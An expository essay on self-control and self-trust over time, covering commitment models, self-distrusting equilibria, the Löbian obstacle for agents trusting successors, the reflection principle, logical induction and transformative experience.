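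The fear of a lapse restrains her only if she expects to remember it. In this example, a weak-willed woman who would forget more than four lapses in seven always gives up. A diary may help, although she will be tempted to leave out the bad days. Bénabou and Tirole show that the diary can still work if an honest entry takes little effort and a convincing false one takes more, because she then reads a blank page as a sign that she gave up.

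The model also requires people to draw sensible conclusions from their own record, but they often don't. For example, the investors who expected to make mistakes chose correctly round after round without becoming more confident.

### When a rule becomes too strict

Finishing is not always worth the effort. Suppose the woman is ill and finishing takes 11.5 units of effort instead of 8. By her own calm judgement, finishing is then worth 8.5 and giving up is worth 9, so she should stop.

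She may carry on anyway if she has a strong will and fears she will doubt it later. With a one in ten chance of illness, starting work on Sunday is worth 11.7 to her, 3.7 more than a day off. If she expects to lose confidence and take Sunday off after a lapse, she loses 0.8 × 3.7 = 2.96 by giving up, as valued on Saturday afternoon. Finishing while ill leaves her only 2.7 worse off, so she finishes. Bénabou and Tirole call such behaviour compulsive, and use it to explain misers and workaholics. These people are afraid of having too little self-control, though an observer might think they care too much about the future.

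A more flexible rule would be to finish unless she is ill. If she will reliably remember whether she was ill, she can count a lapse on a healthy day against herself and excuse one on a sick day. A reasonably confident woman can keep this rule. But it fails if she can always persuade herself afterwards that she was ill. Strong-willed and weak-willed people who kept the rule would behave the same way, so she would learn nothing from a lapse. A weak-willed woman would then give up on healthy days too, because she would lose nothing by it. According to Bénabou and Tirole, easy excuses therefore make weak-willed people give in more often and strong-willed people stricter with themselves.

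Some people seem to know that their rules are too strict. In a 2002 study, Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson asked people to choose in advance what they would receive if they won a prize. About 25 per cent chose a luxury such as a massage over cash of equal or greater value, while only 8 per cent chose credit towards groceries over cash. Those who chose the luxury said they feared they would spend the cash on things like rent, so they were using the prize as a commitment device to make themselves enjoy something.

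### Reputation between a day self and a night self

A person who already knows how strong her will is might still keep a rule to protect her reputation with her later selves. The online essay *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a model of this by the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025). A "day" self makes commitments and a "night" self decides whether to carry them out. Because the two interact repeatedly, the night self has a reason to build a reputation for keeping the day self's commitments.

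Suppose that staying up late is worth 3 to the night self. If it goes to bed on time, the day self will trust it and do it a favour worth 1 on every later evening. With a discount factor of 0.9, those favours are worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, so the night self goes to bed.

The main assumption in de Font-Reaulx's game, as the essay points out, is that the same day self and the same night self return in every round, although each round represents a different day. If Monday's night self exists only on Monday, a different self will receive Tuesday's favour, so Monday's night self needs another reason to go to bed, such as caring about its successors. Ainslie's account includes such a reason, because the present self already gives some weight to later rewards.

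Bénabou and Tirole chose a model of learning rather than a repeated game in which the agent knows its own will. They objected that the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, and that after a lapse the selves might agree to forget the threatened punishment and start again.

### Distrust that nobody tests

Both objections apply to the self-distrusting equilibria in *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*. In the essay's framework, each self knows what has happened so far and takes the best action given what it believes later selves will do. This is close to sophisticated choice, which He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, call an intrapersonal equilibrium. Economists mostly use that idea for people whose preferences change over time. The essay shows that selves can fail to cooperate even when they all want the same thing.

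One of its characters, Dean, thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he stays up late because he doesn't believe he would work hard the next day even if he were rested. Another, Charlie, stays up because she would feel guilty about resting after an unproductive day. She is tired the next day, gets little done, and feels guilty again.

In a hypothetical example, a woman chooses each day between following a strict routine (worth 1), having an easy day (worth 3) and doing nothing (worth 0). All her selves discount the future exponentially with a factor of 0.9, so their preferences never reverse. But each self believes that after a single easy day, every later self will do nothing forever.

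| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| She follows the routine every day | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| She has one easy day, then does nothing for ever | 3 |
| She takes every day easy | 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 |

Each self compares 10 with 3 and keeps to the routine. This is an equilibrium because no self can do better by changing only its own action, given how it expects the others to respond. The selves could get 30 if they trusted one another.

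The fear that keeps the woman's selves to the routine is unfounded. Suppose she has an easy day after all. Even if her next self believes that all later selves will do nothing, it gets 3 from another easy day and 0 from doing nothing, so it has no reason to carry out the threat of doing nothing, as the others expect it to. The self-distrusting equilibrium is therefore not subgame perfect, which would require every self's strategy to be a best response after any possible history, including those that never occur.

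In this example, only taking every day easy passes it. Let v be the lowest value that any self could expect, after any history, in a subgame perfect equilibrium. That self could take an easy day, worth 3, and leave its successor with at least v. So

v ≥ 3 + 0.9v

which means that v is at least 30, the most that anyone can get.

The false belief can still last for ever, because this woman, like the one who always sets the late alarm, never tests it. She also expects to lose by testing it. If she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that her later selves would go on taking things easy and a 90 per cent chance that they would do nothing, an easy day would be worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, still less than the routine. She would take the risk only if she put the chance above 26 per cent.

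*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* argues that subgame perfection is not decisive, because people do carry out costly threats, for example by taking revenge. An agent who thought she was completely untrustworthy might actually do nothing forever after one easy day, but she would then have a motive to punish herself that the example's rewards don't include.

The collapse in Bénabou and Tirole's model is easier to believe because nobody has to carry out a threat. The woman takes Sunday off because she has learned that her will is weak and she would probably give up. In the routine example, the later selves learn no such thing from an easy day.

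### Whether an identity can replace a forecast

People rarely work out what their later selves will believe about one another. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink just because she thinks of herself as someone who doesn't drink. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* conjectures that, for some agents, a stable identity can replace explicit forecasts. Each self respects the identity and expects the others to respect it too. The essay compares it to a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that people can keep to without negotiating where it should go. Relying on an identity would take much less thought than predicting a long chain of selves who are all predicting one another.

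The essay doesn't prove this or define identity in general. Its one simple example is an agent that intends to repeat a fixed sequence of actions, which is more or less a habit. The framework includes each self's beliefs about what later selves will do, but leaves out its beliefs about what those selves believe. The framework also has no way to predict which equilibrium an agent will settle on. The essay lists these two gaps as problems to solve before any theorem would be satisfying.

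Even with a proof, an identity could keep an agent in a bad arrangement. Dean thinks of himself as hard-working, which helps keep him up at night. The woman with the strict routine could think of herself as disciplined and never discover that she could have had three times as much.

Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, describes more exactly what a shared identity might be. She extends game theory so that the person over time can count as an agent, much as a team can, alongside the self of the moment. A woman who reasoned as the person over time would compare whole sequences of days and choose the one worth 30. But this helps only if she reasons that way when she is tempted, and she may not.

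An identity may also depend on a forecast. Ainslie thinks that people experience their strongest commitments as character traits, such as not being the kind of person who gets drunk, and that a single lapse damages these commitments most. If he is right, the alcoholic's identity restrains her partly because she expects one drink to destroy it. She may make this forecast without noticing, and the essay concedes that much thinking is unconscious.

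Monterosso's angel could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the angel assures the alcoholic that she will be sober from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. If she had been refusing to drink only to protect her later sobriety, she now has no reason to refuse. If she still refuses because drinking is not something she does, her identity affects her choice even when her later sobriety is not at stake. Nobody can run this test, but an experimenter could approximate it by having people commit to their later choices in advance, then seeing whether those with a strong identity still resist temptation today.

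## Trusting a future self that cannot be simulated

A recovering alcoholic who wonders whether she will refuse a drink tomorrow can imagine someone offering her one. Imagination helps much less when the later choice depends on something the person has yet to learn or work out. A chess player who plans to take a year of lessons before a tournament can't simulate her later self to find out which move she will make in a difficult position. If she could work out that move now, she would already play as well as she hopes to after the lessons.

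She can still expect the move to be a good one, and enter the tournament for that reason. Her confidence rests on general facts about her later self, who will have studied more games and will still want to win. Reasoning this way about a mind whose exact choices one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that a writer could not portray characters much cleverer than himself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a paper on the subject for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they wanted an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is now.

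LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which justified their belief that it was trying to win and would be good at it. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* adds a rule for formal work on the problem: an agent should mention its successor's actions only in general statements. For example, it may reason that every move its successor makes will be sound, but not that its successor will move a knight.

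### The Löbian obstacle

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that to trust its successors, an agent that reasons only by proof must prove that whatever they conclude will be true. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why such an agent has trouble trusting even an exact copy of itself.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action will achieve its goal. The agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

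1. The agent must first prove that building the successor will achieve the goal.
2. It can't predict what the successor will do, so it has to show that any action the successor takes will achieve the goal.
3. It knows that the successor will have a proof in T that its action works.
4. The agent therefore needs to prove that if T contains a proof that an action works, the action does work.

By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, T can prove the statement in step 4 only for actions that it can already prove will work. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, the agent would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which is the work it wanted to leave to the successor.

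A later version of the same agent also counts as a successor. A mathematician who proved a result last year and has forgotten the proof will still use the result if her notes record that she proved it. An agent of this kind could not do so, because it has no way of getting from "I proved this" to "this is true". A successor that uses a stronger system than T is even harder to trust, since its proofs include all those in T and more.

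### Ways round the obstacle

The agent can build a successor that uses a weaker system, because T can prove that some weaker systems are sound. But that successor must build a weaker one in turn, so each can prove less than the one before. If there are ten systems, each able to prove the soundness only of those below it, and the agent starts with the strongest, the line ends after nine successors.

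Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a way for every agent in the line to use the same system. The system contains an unspecified number, κ, and the agents try to achieve the goal for κ steps. Each agent trusts its successor's proofs only with κ reduced by one. The line can then go on without limit, but each agent can vouch for the goal only for a finite, unspecified number of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that such methods only partly solve the underlying puzzle.

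The agent could instead lower its standard and accept any successor that commits to acting only on proofs in T and to building only successors that do the same. It would then not have to prove that those proofs are sound. But it would also no longer check whether following the rule will achieve its goal, and it could not replace T if it found something better.

Adding the missing trust as an assumption is dangerous, as Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows. An agent has to make sure that a button is eventually pressed, no matter on which day. It can press the button today or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself. It trusts that whatever tomorrow's version does, that version will first have a valid proof that the button will eventually be pressed, so it leaves the button alone. Every later version reasons the same way. Each has a proof that the button will be pressed, but none of them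 presses it. A deadline would prevent this, because the last version could not leave the button to a later one.

All these agents require certainty. An agent that reasons with probabilities can instead rely on a successor that is very likely to be right. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle, but the agent still needs a reason to think its successor's judgments are reliable.

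### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for how a person's present opinions should relate to her later ones:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Here P₀ and P₁ are her probabilities now and later. If she supposes that tomorrow she will think rain 80 per cent likely, then on that supposition she should think it 80 per cent likely now. She doesn't need to know what she will have seen by then or how she will have reasoned. It also follows that she can't expect her opinion to move in a particular direction. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 80 per cent or at 20 per cent, she should be at 50 per cent today.

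The principle fails when a person expects to forget something. In William Talbott's 1991 example, someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain that he did, but he knows that in a year he will have forgotten this particular dinner. If he eats spaghetti one night in ten, he will then think it 10 per cent likely that he had it tonight. It would be absurd for him to doubt now that he ate spaghetti because he will be unsure later.

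It also fails when she expects something to impair her judgement. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people sure they can fly. Alcohol is a more ordinary example. If she expects to drink heavily at a party, she may know that by midnight she will be 90 per cent sure she can drive home safely, but this gives her no reason to think so this afternoon.

Van Fraassen defended his principle by comparing a belief to a promise. On his view, someone who gives an opinion also stands behind the way she forms opinions, and she undermines that commitment if she adds that her later opinions will be unreliable. Marušić objects similarly to people who predict that they will break their resolutions. But the woman should hand over her car keys before the party, and she can't explain why without saying that her later opinion will be unreliable.

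Most philosophers have restricted the principle instead. Rachael Briggs showed in 2009 that a version of it follows from the ordinary laws of probability if the person is certain that she will lose no information, learn only truths and update on them correctly. This does little to help someone who doubts her later self, because it assumes that those doubts are groundless.

Reflection also causes trouble when the later self doubts her own judgement. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert "modest" if she is not certain that she deserves deference. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that her opinions are the ones to follow. Anyone who defers to her completely is certain that they are, but must also adopt all her opinions, including that 90 per cent confidence, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

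Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using her opinions instead of one's own. It follows that if the expert is at least 80 per cent sure of something, the person who defers to her should be at least 80 per cent sure too. That person does not have to match the expert's exact figure, which removes the contradiction. A planner can therefore trust a later self who is better informed but still unsure of her own judgement.

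### How a logical inductor trusts itself

Briggs's conditions don't fit a person who expects to learn by thinking. Ordinary probability theory treats her as if she already knew every consequence of her beliefs, so she could learn nothing by working through a long calculation. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues described an algorithm that avoids this assumption. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the results of long computations and about its own probabilities. It then refines these probabilities day by day. They call any process that meets their standard a logical inductor.

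The standard treats probabilities as prices. If a statement has a probability of 0.6 today, traders can buy or sell tickets at 60 cents each, and each ticket pays a dollar if the statement is true. The prices meet the standard if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Such a process comes to trust its later self. Roughly, for a statement φ, a day n and a later day m,

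Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

In words, its present probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, is at least about p. The symbol ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows. This is close to the deference that Dorst and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the inductor repeatedly broke this rule, pricing tickets at 50 cents on the supposition that their later price would be above 70 cents. A trader could buy them on terms that cancel the sale if the later price is not above 70 cents, and otherwise sell them at that later price. She would gain over 20 cents each time the sale stood, so the prices would fail the standard. The trader needs to know only that the later price tends to be higher, and the inductor likewise learns to trust its later prices without calculating them.

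The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a condition that takes effect gradually near p. Without this change, a sentence such as "my later probability for this sentence is below p" would be a counterexample, because it is false whenever the later probability is above p.

The result applies only in the long run. Demski and two colleagues have since pointed out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The later self in the theorem is also the same process after more thinking, with nothing forgotten and no drug taken. So the theorem does not help the woman at the party, though it gives some support to a mathematician who expects to be right more often after ten more years of work.

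### Trust as having no wish to interfere

An agent with accurate beliefs can still make bad choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) therefore says that an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. This depends on which modifications are possible, so an agent may trust itself when it can make only crude changes but not when it can make subtle ones. The paper applies the same definition to people who rely on AI systems and to AI systems that leave people free to correct them.

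In a standard problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, most agents will see only a loss of $10 and refuse. An agent that foresees this will want to modify itself before the toss so that it will pay, so by this definition it doesn't trust its later self.

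Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10. This resembles resolute choice, except that the agent does not need to have made a plan.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. They do not find this result very satisfying, because an agent that has already chosen every later action has no future choices left to trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle" requires a theory of self-trust to work even when the agent can't predict its later actions.

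In an earlier version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, which can lead it to a worse outcome than it could have reached. Suppose the agent must twice press either a red or a green button, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is less than one-third likely to press green, it will press red. Like the self-distrusting agents described earlier, it would then do better if it could force its other self to change.

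Demski and colleagues therefore assume that traps like this do not arise, that a modification can change only one later response, and that forcing a response is worth no more than giving the same response unforced. The agent knows that it will later follow its decision rule, but not which action the rule will recommend. Under these assumptions, and one more, it again has no reason to interfere.

The theorem's remaining assumption is that the agent values leaving a choice to its later self at least as highly as forcing any of the options now. Suppose it will later choose between two options after a long calculation, and for now it values the first at 6 and the second at 4. The assumption requires it to value the open choice at 6 or more. If it instead expects its later self to blunder and values the open choice at 5, it will force itself to take the first option. Demski and colleagues admit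 that the assumption is rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it can gain at most ε by modifying itself. For example, an agent that values the open choice at 5.5 instead of 6 can gain at most 0.5. If the agent learns from its results, the average size of this error shrinks towards zero. But one version of the proof requires the agent to explore, so an agent that always fixes its later choice in advance may never learn that it could have trusted itself.

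Demski has since moved away from trying to perfect a decision theory. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he now models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. This is harder than trusting one's own later opinions, because the AI inductor is not a later version of the human one.

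### When the later self wants something else

If a person and her later self have the same values, there is little practical difference between trusting that self's opinions and trusting her to make decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes earlier results showing that these two kinds of trust go together under standard conditions. When the values differ, a person can accept everything an expert believes and still have good reason not to let the expert decide.

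Suppose a woman can accept a job now that is worth 7 to her, or wait a month and choose between two others. One of those will be worth 10 and the other nothing, and she won't know which is which until then. If her values stay the same, waiting is worth 10. If there is a chance q that her values will change so that she picks the job worth nothing by her present standards, waiting is worth 10(1 − q), so she should wait only if q is below 0.3.

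Under this calculation, she decides what to do by her present values. She might instead think that she should do whatever her later self will be glad she did. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that this reasoning is often but not always good. A fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby will probably love the child and be glad she had it, but it does not follow that she should have a baby at fourteen. Later regret is not always a reason either. Hinchman's woman who is about to join a cult should not avoid her parents now just because of her later regret.

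### Experiences that imagination cannot reach

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot imagine what the outcomes of some choices will be like, even when their reasoning is unimpaired. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting a durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most, and having a first child can be transformative in both ways.

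Paul starts with the usual way of deciding whether to have a child. A woman imagines her life with a child and without one, and compares how much she would value each. Much of the value of having a child depends on what it would be like for her, and Paul thinks she can't know this beforehand, so she can't put a value on that life by imagining it. If having the child would also change her values, she must also decide whether to use the values she has now or those she would acquire.

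Asking people who have already made a choice may not tell someone whether to make it too. In Paul's best-known example, a person has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand. But becoming vampires has changed what they enjoy, so their approval may show only that people like being vampires after the change.

Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera (2020) object that Paul's view has an implausible implication. Paul accepts that people can know it would be bad to be eaten alive by sharks without knowing what it is like. But we can then imagine a series of outcomes, each slightly less horrible than the last, and her view implies that at some point a small improvement makes an outcome impossible to evaluate. Their objection suggests that people can often make at least a rough judgement about an experience they can't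 imagine.

Richard Pettigrew replies that a person can treat her ignorance of how much she would value an experience like any other uncertainty. Suppose 70 per cent of people like her value parenthood at 10 and the rest at −4, while she values life without a child at 5. Having a child then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, so she should have one. Poon and colleagues recommend the same outside approach for predicting one's own behaviour.

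Paul objects that the figures may not fit this particular woman, and that by relying on them she would set aside her own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of her life. The first objection applies to any forecast based on other people's experience, and such forecasts are often more accurate than people's predictions about themselves. But the evidence for this is mostly about what people do, and what they come to value may be harder to measure. Even if she does set aside her own point of view, her decision may still be rational, though she might lose something by making it this way.

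In a later book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew deals with the change in values by giving weight to both selves. Suppose the woman now values parenthood at 2 and life without a child at 6, but would value parenthood at 9 if she became a parent. If she stays childless, her values will not change. With a weight w on the values she would acquire, parenthood is worth

2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

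This is more than 6 only if w is above about 0.57. The method makes her difficulty precise, but she still has to choose the weight, and the method assumes that 6 on one self's scale means the same as 6 on the other's.

Paul suggests that the woman ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become. That may be a reasonable basis for choosing to become a parent. But someone can want this and still have good evidence that she would be miserable, and she would be unwise to ignore that evidence.

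### What takes the place of simulation

Each of these kinds of trust spares the planner a prediction she can't make, but she has to assume something else.

| Basis for trust | What she need not predict | What she assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Which actions her successor will take | The successor uses a weaker system, or a limited guarantee is enough |
| The restricted reflection principle | What she will learn | She will forget nothing and respond correctly to true evidence |
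| Logical induction | The result of further thinking | The same process continues undisturbed for long enough |
| Demski and colleagues' theorems | Which action she will choose | Her decision rule chooses well and does not lead her into traps |
| Other people's experience | What her new life will be like | She resembles those people, and she knows how much her new values should count |

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. The chess player can look at how much other pupils improved after a year of lessons. The woman on her way to the party already knows that drink impairs her judgement, so she has no excuse for relying on the opinion she will have at midnight. No one can check in advance that a decision rule will choose well in every situation.

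Knowing more does not make a person better at resisting temptation. A chess player who takes lessons can rely on her later self to find good moves that she cannot foresee today. But if the lessons start at seven in the morning, she still has to predict whether she will get up for them.
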